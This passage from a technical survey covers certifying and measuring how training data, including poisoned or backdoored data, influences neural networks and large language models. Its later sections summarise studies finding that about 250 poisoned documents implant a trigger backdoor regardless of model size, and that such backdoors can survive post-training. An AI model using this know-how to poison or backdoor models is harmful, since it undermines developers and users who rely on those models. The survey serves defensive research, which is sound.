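The neural tangent kernel $Q(x,x')$ measures how strongly a training step on $x'$ changes a network's output at $x$. It is the inner product of the network's gradients at the two inputs, averaged over random starting weights. As a network becomes infinitely wide, training it with a suitable loss becomes equivalent to fitting a support vector machine, a classical model whose score for a test input $t$ is

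$$\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q(t,x_i).$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of training example $i$, written as 1 or −1, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight between 0 and a limit $C$.

In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues used this formula to derive the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks. Changing a label also changes the $\alpha_i$, so they wrote the conditions for an optimal fit into a mixed-integer program. The program needs three yes-or-no variables per labelled example, which limits it to small training sets. They applied the method to graphs, where a network classifies nodes using the links between them and only a few nodes have labels.

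On a two-class version of the Cora-ML graph with 20 labelled nodes, they certified predictions against any one flipped label. Certified accuracy was 79.1% for the most robust network and 22.7% for one that did not use the links. For these figures, the attacker could choose a different label to flip for each test node. When the attacker had to use the same flips for all test nodes, a standard graph network kept 86.4% of its predictions after one flip and 55.6% after two.

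*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the same equivalence to certify against changes to the nodes' features, including backdoors. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that its certificates are not exact.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues removed the need for a mixed-integer program when the limit $C$ is small enough. Every $\alpha_i$ then equals $C$ whatever the labels are, so each training example contributes a fixed amount to the score, and flipping its label reverses the sign of that contribution. As with two-class least squares, flipping the labels with the largest contributions first gives the exact number of flips needed to change the prediction. If the contributions add up to 10 and the largest are 2.5, 2 and 1, two flips reduce the score to 1 and a third makes it −1, so the certified radius is 2.

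This scales to all of CIFAR-10, where a single model had nontrivial certified accuracy for up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the total. Levine and Feizi's voting method certified nothing beyond 500. But the model was simple, with features learned without labels and one infinitely wide hidden layer with no nonlinear step. It amounts to a weighted vote among similar training images.

For a real network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the difference from the formula shrinks in proportion to $\ln(w)/\sqrt{w}$, with high probability. This factor is 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million. The constant of proportionality is unspecified, so the result doesn't give a usable error limit for a particular network.

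### Compared with smoothing

AGT certifies the network that the developer will use. It needs no noisy copies of the data and has no sampling error. The training procedure stays the same, except for clipping when examples can be replaced. On MNIST, AGT took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours for a vote among 3,000 models.

AGT requires access to every gradient, the order of the data and the starting weights. Smoothing and voting require only the models' answers, and their formulas don't depend on how long each model trains. AGT's intervals widen with every training step, and the earlier DP-SGD example took 3,516 steps, over a thousand times as many as AGT's MNIST run. AGT also requires a new certificate for each random seed.

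AGT's bounds can be combined with voting. Mohgaonkar and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into a few parts, trained a linear model on each and used AGT's bounds to find how many flipped labels each model could withstand. This gave substantially stronger certificates than the standard voting formula.

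## Measured influence compared with guaranteed limits

A certificate covers the most damaging training example anyone could construct, but most examples in a real dataset have far less effect. Researchers have measured the influence of single examples, and in a few cases the measurements can be compared with a guaranteed limit.

### Retraining without one example

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures the influence of a single training example. The developer trains many models with that example and many without it, then compares how often the two groups label a test input correctly.

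Estimating the influence of one example with standard error $\sigma$ takes a number of training runs proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) calculates that measuring the influence of every example in a dataset of 50,000 with a standard error below 0.1 would take millions of training runs.

Small effects are even harder to detect. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a language model with 300 million parameters varied between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of about 0.008. If removing one document changed the loss by 0.001, it would take about 540 runs with the document and 540 without it for the effect to reach two standard errors.

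### Influence functions

An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples, $\theta^*$ the weights that minimize it, and $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on example $z$. Reducing the weight of $z$ in the average by $\epsilon$ changes the objective to $J(\theta)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, and $\epsilon = 1/n$ removes $z$.

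At the new minimum, the gradient of $J$ must equal $\epsilon$ times the gradient of $L(z,\theta)$. Near $\theta^*$, the gradient of $J$ is approximately $H(\theta-\theta^*)$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ and describes how sharply the loss curves. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta^* + \frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The estimated change in the loss on a test example $t$ is then

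$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(t,\theta^*)^T H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

In the one-weight example used for Abstract Gradient Training, the best weight is the average of the five targets, 0.4. Removing the target −0.2 raises the average to 0.55, while the formula gives an estimate of 0.52. The approximation improves as the dataset grows because each example has a smaller effect.

For a network with 11 million weights, $H$ has more than $10^{14}$ entries, so researchers approximate the product $H^{-1}\nabla L$ without storing the matrix. They also usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $H$, a step called damping, because the Hessian of a neural network may have no inverse.

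Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested whether the estimates match retraining. They trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST, removed 20 random training images one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes after retraining. The table gives the correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | A modified objective (explained below) |
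|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates did not predict the result of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues reported five rank correlations between the estimates and the retraining results, all between −0.08 and 0.12. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since they retrained only once for each removed image.

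Most of the gap between the influence estimates and the results of retraining has three causes. The influence formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, but a neural network's loss has many, and retraining can end at a different one. Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the original ones, which retraining doesn't do. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from further training on the other examples. For logistic regression, a linear classifier whose penalized loss has only one minimum, the estimates matched retraining well.

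The last column describes what influence functions predict for neural networks. The procedure starts from the trained network and raises its loss on the chosen example, while penalizing changes to the weights and to the predictions on the training data. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this function as the target for language models. The function can help find mislabelled examples, but it doesn't show what a model would have predicted without the example in its training data.

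*MAGIC* (2025) avoids the assumption of a single minimum by differentiating through the entire training run. It gives each training example a weight of 1, treats the final test loss as a function of all these weights, and computes the exact derivative. When random 1% subsets were dropped from the instruction data used to train Gemma-2B, a language model, the predicted test losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones. Earlier methods did no better than random guessing. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing this derivative takes about as much compute as training the model. The same derivative can be used to estimate the effect of removing any subset, but a separate one is required for each test input.

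Influence estimates for large models are therefore much better than the 2022 results suggest. But *MAGIC* predicts how one particular training run would have changed, and it does so by extrapolating linearly from the data the developer has.

### Training on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang found a way to estimate leave-one-out effects for every example at once with less computation. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they then compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained with any given example and 1,200 without it, so the standard error of the difference is at most 0.017. Reaching the same precision by leaving out each of 50,000 examples separately would take about 42 million training runs.

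"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" calls a training example memorized if including it in the training data greatly raises the chance that the network labels it correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, 18,099 images met a threshold of at least 25 percentage points. The paper then looks for memorized images that also raised the chance of a correct label for a test image of the same class by at least 15 points.

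| Dataset | Pairs of training and test images | Test images affected | Share of the test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Influences above 40 points almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. Below that, the paired images mostly looked alike but came from different series. The counts are slightly uncertain because estimates near the threshold can fall on either side of it. When Feldman and Zhang ran the CIFAR-100 selection twice with 2,000 networks each, about 82% of the pairs in each run also appeared in the other.

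To check whether the pairs were real, all the training images in them were removed from CIFAR-100 and the model was retrained. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the affected images accounted for nearly all of that drop.

These results can be compared directly with the guarantee for subbagging, because the average vote of networks trained on random 70% subsets is a subbagged prediction. Removing a single example can never move that vote by more than 70 points. Removing an image with an influence of 15 points moves it by 10.5 points, since 30% of the networks were not trained on that image. By a theorem of Soloff and colleagues, at most 52 training images can each move any one prediction that far. For 91% of CIFAR-100 test images, Feldman and Zhang found no image with that much influence among the memorized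 training images of the same class, and for most of the others they found exactly one.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut relevant to several of the certificates described earlier. They trained the whole network once on all the data, froze its features and retrained only the last layer on each subset. The number of memorized images fell from 18,099 to 38 because the frozen features already reflected the labels. A small measured influence on the last layer, or a certificate for that layer, therefore doesn't limit the influence of an example that also helped train the features.

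### The price of a strict limit

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate learning can require single examples to have a large influence. He models a dataset as a mixture of many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. Some groups appear only once in the training data. Such a group may make up about $1/n$ of future inputs, which makes its label worth learning, or it may be so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner that ignores all such examples also ignores the useful ones.

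Let $\tau$ be the expected frequency of a group, given that exactly one of its members appeared in the training data. Feldman proves that a learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least $\tau$ for each such group whose training label the learner fails to reproduce. Suppose there are 50,000 groups and $n = 50{,}000$ examples, and the $i$-th most common group has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Then $\tau$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only members of their group in the data.

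A limit on influence prevents the learner from fitting these examples. If no example can change a vote share by more than $\gamma$, and the other data give no clue to the label, a single example can raise the chance of its correct label from $1/L$ to at most $1/L+\gamma$, where $L$ is the number of classes. For ten classes, the additional error is therefore at least

$$0.17\times0.47\times(0.9-\gamma).$$

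In this example, limiting influence to 1 percentage point, as voting among 100 models does, lowers accuracy by at least 7 points. The 38-point limit that comes with $\mu = 1$ in Gaussian differential privacy lowers it by at least 4 points. The best possible learner already has an error of about 15%, because some groups don't appear in the training data.

This price depends on several conditions:

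- Groups with a frequency of about $1/n$ must make up a substantial share of the data. If every group is either common or extremely rare, ignoring single examples costs almost nothing.
- The remaining data must not reveal the label. Good features learned from other sources can weaken this condition.
- Learning one example must change the predictions for the rest of its group. Feldman proves this for some linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers and considers it likely for deep networks.
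- The observed label must be more likely to be correct than any other. With noisy labels, the price shrinks in proportion to the margin by which this holds.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorizing wrong labels can reduce accuracy when those labels are common, and that it is unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang's removal experiment supports the argument for CIFAR-100. On MNIST, where the two found only 35 pairs, a vote among 1,200 models still reached 95.9% accuracy.

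Limiting influence can increase error more for small groups than for large ones. In one of Feldman's calculations, two populations have the same structure, but one contributes 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. Limiting influence to 50 points adds 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger population and 3.5 for the smaller.

Methods that limit each training example's influence on every prediction, such as voting over small parts of the data and differential privacy, can lose accuracy on rare cases that the model would need to memorize. A method that certifies predictions one at a time can let the model memorize these cases and leave those predictions uncertified. But if a correct prediction depends on one training example, no sound method can certify it against that example's removal.

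### Influence as the difficulty of telling two datasets apart

An average effect can hide important differences between examples. *f-INE* describes one training example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and another whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise changes nothing. The average effects are equal, but a developer who trains once should care more about the first example, while one who trains many models and keeps the best should care more about the second.

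The paper defines the f-influence of an example, or a group of examples, as the whole trade-off between false alarms and misses for someone who sees a test result and guesses whether the group was in the training data. Differential privacy limits the same trade-off for all neighbouring datasets, whereas f-influence describes it for one dataset and one test input. If training satisfies $\mu$-Gaussian differential privacy for the removal of any one record, no single record can have an f-influence stronger than $\mu$.

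When training takes many small steps, this trade-off becomes nearly Gaussian, as in the analysis of DP-SGD. A single number $\mu$ then describes the influence, and its sign gives the direction.

Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the method, also called f-INE, collects its evidence during one run:

1. At regular points in training, compute the gradient of the loss on the test example.
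2. Measure how closely it aligns with the gradients of a random batch that includes the suspect group, and with those of a batch that excludes it.
3. Subtract the corresponding signal from a second, auxiliary model to remove trends that both share.
4. Try every threshold for separating the two sets of measurements. For a false-alarm rate $a$ and a miss rate $b$, compute $\Phi^{-1}(1-a)-\Phi^{-1}(b)$, and keep the value with the largest magnitude.

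*f-INE*'s influence scores are stable across random seeds. The researchers compared the examples each method selected under different seeds, with 1 meaning identical selections. *f-INE* reached 0.938, compared with 0.736 for TRAK, which averages over several models, and 0.567 for influence functions.

They also tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For each of two topics, Joe Biden and abortion, they added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers to a clean set of training instructions. After fine-tuning, negative answers to test questions rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. When f-INE ranked all the training instructions by influence, the top fifth contained more than 60% of the poisoned ones about Biden. The top fifth ranked by LESS, which uses only the average alignment of the gradients, contained 44%.

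That makes f-INE useful for deciding which data to inspect, although more than a third of the poisoned instructions could lie outside the top fifth. Its score is only a rough estimate of the quantity in the definition. Both sets of measurements come from models trained on the full dataset, so the method does not measure training without the suspect group. Choosing the most favourable threshold also raises the score, because it picks out chance differences along with real ones.

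### Privacy audits

A reliably measured influence sets a lower limit on the privacy parameter. Suppose 90% of networks trained with a certain image classify it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do. Under $\mu$-Gaussian privacy, removing the image could not lower the share below $\Phi(1.28-\mu)$. That bound is 20% or less only if $\mu$ is at least 2.1, so a claim of $\mu=1$ for this training procedure would be false.

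A privacy audit searches for the strongest evidence of this kind. The auditor plants a canary, an unusual example such as a mislabelled image, and trains many models with and without it. The auditor then picks a rule for guessing from a model whether the canary was in its data. If the rule has a false-alarm rate $a$ and a miss rate $b$, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1-b-\delta}{a}.$$

To make this a valid lower limit, the auditor replaces the measured rates with upper confidence bounds. With 200 models of each kind, the auditor can prove only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 4.0, at 95% confidence, even if the rule never errs. Many auditors therefore assume that the trade-off has a Gaussian shape and extrapolate, which gives larger values but isn't always valid.

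In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) used this extrapolation to audit DP-SGD with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 10. They trained 400 models for each audit and examined only the finished models.

| Canary | Audited $\varepsilon$, CIFAR-10 | Audited $\varepsilon$, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| Adversarially altered image | 1.14 | 3.03 |
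| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 3.46 |

The gap is larger than it looks, because $\varepsilon$ is an exponent. The proof allows one example to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 22,000, while the strongest audit in the table found evidence for a factor of 32.

The gap between the measured and proven $\varepsilon$ narrows when the auditor sees more of the training process. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave the auditor every noisy gradient and used 5,000 canaries in a single training run on CIFAR-10. Each canary's score is the sum of how far the noisy gradients point in its direction, so the scores of canaries inside and outside the training data form two nearly Gaussian groups. The audit found that $\varepsilon$ was at least 6.65, compared with a proven upper limit of 8. Two earlier single-run audits found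 lower bounds of 4.70 and 3.33 for the same training procedure, so most of the gap in those audits came from weak tests.

The low figures for finished models may have the same cause. Modi and colleagues note that other teams have obtained nearly tight audits from the final model alone. They also built a filter that repeatedly drops the training examples with the most extreme gradients, and proved that the guarantee stays at $\varepsilon = 10$. With the filter, the audited values in the table fell to between 0 and 0.69. They accept that the filtered training could be more private than the proof shows, or that existing audits could be missing the remaining leak.

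### Examples that are not in the data yet

Influence measurements describe existing examples, but an attacker can add a new one. In the dog-and-fish experiment, a developer could have measured the influence of all 1,800 original images and still not known the influence of the image the attacker was about to add. Searching for harmful additions and finding none would not prove that none exists.

Measuring influence one example at a time also doesn't show what happens when several examples change. If a rare image appears twice in the data, removing either copy alone may not change the prediction, even though removing both does. Each copy then has a leave-one-out influence of zero. Measuring influence by training on random 70% subsets would give each copy an influence of about 0.3, because 30% of the subsets without one copy also lack the other.

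Measurements can still expose a false guarantee, because a proof covers only the procedure it describes and the code may do something else. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately introduced three errors into DP-SGD code with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 8. One error set the noise for a clipping limit half as large as the one the code used, which raised the true $\varepsilon$ to 21.98. Their audit showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 15.8, well above the claimed value. It also detected the other two errors, which doubled the number of training steps and the sampling rate, while the weakest of the earlier audits missed all three.

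## What can be guaranteed for large language models

Most of the certificates so far cover small image classifiers. A large language model learns from far more data, in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on much smaller sets of chosen examples, such as good answers to instructions.

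### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

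The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later found that backdoors planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training and are more successful in larger models.

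### Percentages and counts

Given these results, a percentage is a poor way to state a certificate against backdoors. Suppose a certificate covers changes to 0.001% of the training tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the certificate would cover about 1,500 of them for the 13-billion-parameter model, far more than the attack requires, but only about 70 for the 600-million-parameter model, which is too few. A certificate for 250 documents would cover this attack on both models.

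The percentage of corrupted training data still matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the pretraining tokens at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The decline approximately followed a power law in the corrupted share.

Because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant, the radius a certificate must cover doesn't grow with the dataset, which helps the defender. Partition voting trains each model on a separate part of the data, and it takes at least 500 models to withstand 250 added documents, even if all the models agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of the largest model in the study into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens per part, enough for only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Splitting 13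 trillion tokens, the amount Google used for a model described below, would leave 26 billion per part, enough for 1.3 billion parameters.

### The cost of many models

Training those 500 models would take about as much computation as training one 1.3-billion-parameter model on the whole collection. Generating each token, however, would require running all 500, or 650 billion parameters in total. That is as much computation as a very large model needs, but the answers would be closer in quality to those of a small one.

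Methods that add noise to the data or the training process are much less practical, because each vote requires a training run on the full dataset. Hundreds of such runs are infeasible for a model that takes thousands of processors to train once. A developer can train one model with noise, but that doesn't certify the model's answers.

### Voting on text

A vote among classifiers has a winner because they all choose from the same short list of labels. Language models can give the same correct answer in different words, so a vote over whole answers may have no clear winner. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have their models vote on one token at a time. Each model predicts the next token, the most common prediction is added to the answer, and all the models continue from there.

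The vote on the tenth token depends on the first nine, so if an attacker can change the third token, the certificate for the tenth no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker solve this by giving a passage the smallest certified radius of any of its tokens. An attack below that radius can't change the first token, so the vote on the second starts from the same text, and so on through the passage.

The models have to wait for one another after every token. To avoid this, each model can write a phrase of several tokens on its own and cast one vote for the whole phrase. This is faster, but longer phrases split the vote among different wordings.

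Requiring every token to stay the same is also stricter than necessary for most uses. Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability and contrast it with validity, which requires only that the attacker can't make the model give an answer from a chosen set of harmful ones. An attack that changes "You should" to "To" at the start of cleaning instructions breaks stability, but validity fails only if the attacker can make the model recommend, say, mixing bleach with ammonia.

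### Certificates for fine-tuning data

These certificates are most practical for fine-tuning data. The datasets are small, and the starting model is already trained on language, so each voting model can learn something useful from very few examples. In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained models to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part.

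The vote selected the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, to make the vote produce a different valid tool call. Training and deployment took less than two hours on one graphics processor. Answering a request took 150 seconds on one processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

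Certificates for open-ended text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences, each comparing a pair of answers, into 20 parts and trained a separate copy of each model on each part. With only 20 copies voting, no certificate can exceed about 10 changes. The table gives their results for stability with a run-off vote, the method that did best.

| Model | First token certified, 1 change | First token certified, 9 changes | Average certified length, 1 change | Average certified length, 9 changes |
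|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 100% | 62% | 8.1 tokens | 0.8 tokens |
| Gemma2-2B | 100% | 42% | 8.3 tokens | 0.8 tokens |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 100% | 54% | 8.0 tokens | 1.3 tokens |

Against a single changed example, the certificate covers only the first few words of an answer. The validity guarantee, which is that an attacker can't force a specific harmful answer, lasts longer. In a test that assumed the model had already begun such an answer, the guarantee held for another 20 to 25 tokens on average against an attacker who could change one example, and for 8 or 9 tokens against an attacker who could change nine.

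Voting also helped against an attack much larger than the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker ran a published backdoor attack that altered 10% of the preference data, enough to reach every part. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the vote. This result applies only to the attack they tested.

All of these certificates assume that the starting model is clean. If someone poisoned its pretraining data, all 500 copies may inherit the same backdoor and vote unanimously for the attacker's answer. The wrong answer would then have a large certified radius.

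Private fine-tuning has the same gap. Developers can fine-tune a language model with DP-SGD, as *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does for a code-completion model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a private fine-tuning method for language models generally. *VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report from Google, warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the pretraining data remains unprotected.

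### A model pretrained with differential privacy

Google pretrained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, entirely with DP-SGD and released it in September 2025. It was then the largest open model trained this way. Google split and packed the 13 trillion tokens of training text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the privacy guarantee applies to a single sequence. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with an average of 517,989 sequences per batch. The noise added to the summed gradients had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit.

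These figures imply that the model processed about 53 trillion tokens during training, going through each sequence about four times. That is roughly 200 times as much text as Souly and colleagues used for a model 13 times larger. The large batches reduce the effect of the noise.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. The first three rows come from Google's report. The last two come from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026). *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* had each model write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the claims. All figures are percentages.

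| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims in articles about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma used the training data of the older Gemma 2, so comparing it with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. But Ramesh and colleagues also tested an ordinary 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which scored about as well as Gemma 3 on both kinds of article. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, although the test articles were written after GPT-2's training ended.

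A limit on each sequence's influence makes rare facts hard to learn. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, each repeated up to 60 times per pass. At $\varepsilon = 30$, the model learned only the facts that appeared 60 times per pass. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, it learned none. These thresholds come from a small experiment and don't transfer directly to VaultGemma, which learned from far more data.

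Private fine-tuning also produced lower factual accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on new articles about AI, ordinary training raised its share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With $\varepsilon = 16$ the share was 33.8%, and with $\varepsilon = 8$ it was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning.

### What VaultGemma's guarantee means for 1 sequence and for 250

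VaultGemma's published guarantee for one sequence is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$. It compares training on the full data with training in which that sequence is blanked out. If 1% of training runs with a sequence blanked out would produce a model with some bad behaviour, including the sequence can raise this to at most $e^2 \times 1\%$, or 7.4%.

For $k$ sequences, group privacy multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $k$ and raises $\delta$ to

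$$\delta_k = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

The guarantee allows two sequences to raise a behaviour's probability from 1% to 55%. At 13 sequences, $\delta_k$ exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer limits the probability of any behaviour, even one that would never occur without those sequences. For 250 sequences, the permitted factor is $e^{500}$, a number with 218 digits before the decimal point.

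As usual with a tiny $\delta$, the published pair understates the protection, and the training settings give a better estimate. Each sequence has a probability of $q \approx 0.0000408$ of entering a given batch, assuming that the 13 trillion tokens form about 12.7 billion sequences. With noise multiplier $\sigma$ and $T$ steps, the whole run is approximately $\mu$-Gaussian private for one sequence, where

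$$\mu \approx q\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)} \approx 0.047.$$

One sequence can therefore change the probability of any behaviour by at most about 2 percentage points. The table shows the results of both calculations for a behaviour that would appear in 1% of runs without the altered sequences.

| Altered sequences | Limit from the published pair | Approximate limit from the training settings |
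|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 55% | 1.3% |
| 14 | none | 4.7% |
| 50 | none | about 50% |
| 250 | none | practically 100% |

The last column is an estimate, not a proven limit, but it supports Google's informal description of the guarantee. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

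Neither calculation gives useful protection against 250 altered sequences, and 250 poisoned documents would alter about 660, because a document of 1,680 tokens touches between two and three sequences on average. By the same approximation, keeping the 1% below 50% would then take about six times as much noise at every step. The attack might still fail against VaultGemma, since the noise might stop the model from learning the backdoor.

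### What counts as one example

Google's data pipeline can also repeat a document up to seven times, because it samples better sources more often. The guarantee treats every repeated sequence as a separate unit. A 1,680-token document that appears seven times would normally touch at least 14 sequences, and the published pair guarantees nothing when that many sequences change, even if they all come from one document.

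Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi measured the effect of repetition by testing it on 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the continuations exactly, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. This is compatible with Google's result because the guarantee covers one sequence, not all the copies of its content.

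Removing exact duplicates would help, but paraphrases would remain. The choice of unit depends on what the guarantee should protect:

- A sentence or sequence is easy to define, but it gives the weakest protection. *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024) notes that group privacy can turn a sentence-level guarantee into one for whole documents, at the cost of a larger $\varepsilon$.
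- A user covers everything one person wrote. Sinha and McKenna recommend this unit when developers know who wrote what, which they usually don't for web text.
- A secret covers every place where a piece of information appears. *How to DP-fy Your Data* reports an argument that this is the ideal unit for text, since even user-level privacy can leak a secret that several people mention.

An attacker can exploit a badly chosen unit. Anthropic points out that someone who is sure of getting one web page into the training data can make that page longer. With VaultGemma's unit, a longer page counts as more sequences, so the guarantee for the page weakens. In partition voting by document, a page of any length affects only one model, but 250 short pages could affect 250 models. Assigning text by website would confine all of a site's pages to one model, though an attacker could then use many sites.

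### Who is asking for such bounds

Souly and colleagues call for defences that work at scale even when the number of poisoned examples stays constant. The UK AI Security Institute wants more general theory, and asks in its research agenda *Learning Theory* whether a model of the training process could predict how sensitive the weights are to the training data. Abstract Gradient Training proves limits on this sensitivity, but only for small models and short training runs. For larger models, researchers have only estimates, such as the f-influence scores for Llama, and these don't cover examples that an attacker has yet to add.

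The agenda also names a single poisoned data point as a possible cause of serious failure, and calls for bounds that relate an attacker's influence to the resulting harm. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question. Ma and colleagues' bound on the expected cost of an attack is a partial answer. At $\varepsilon = 2$, it is informative for one or two poisoned examples but useless for 250.
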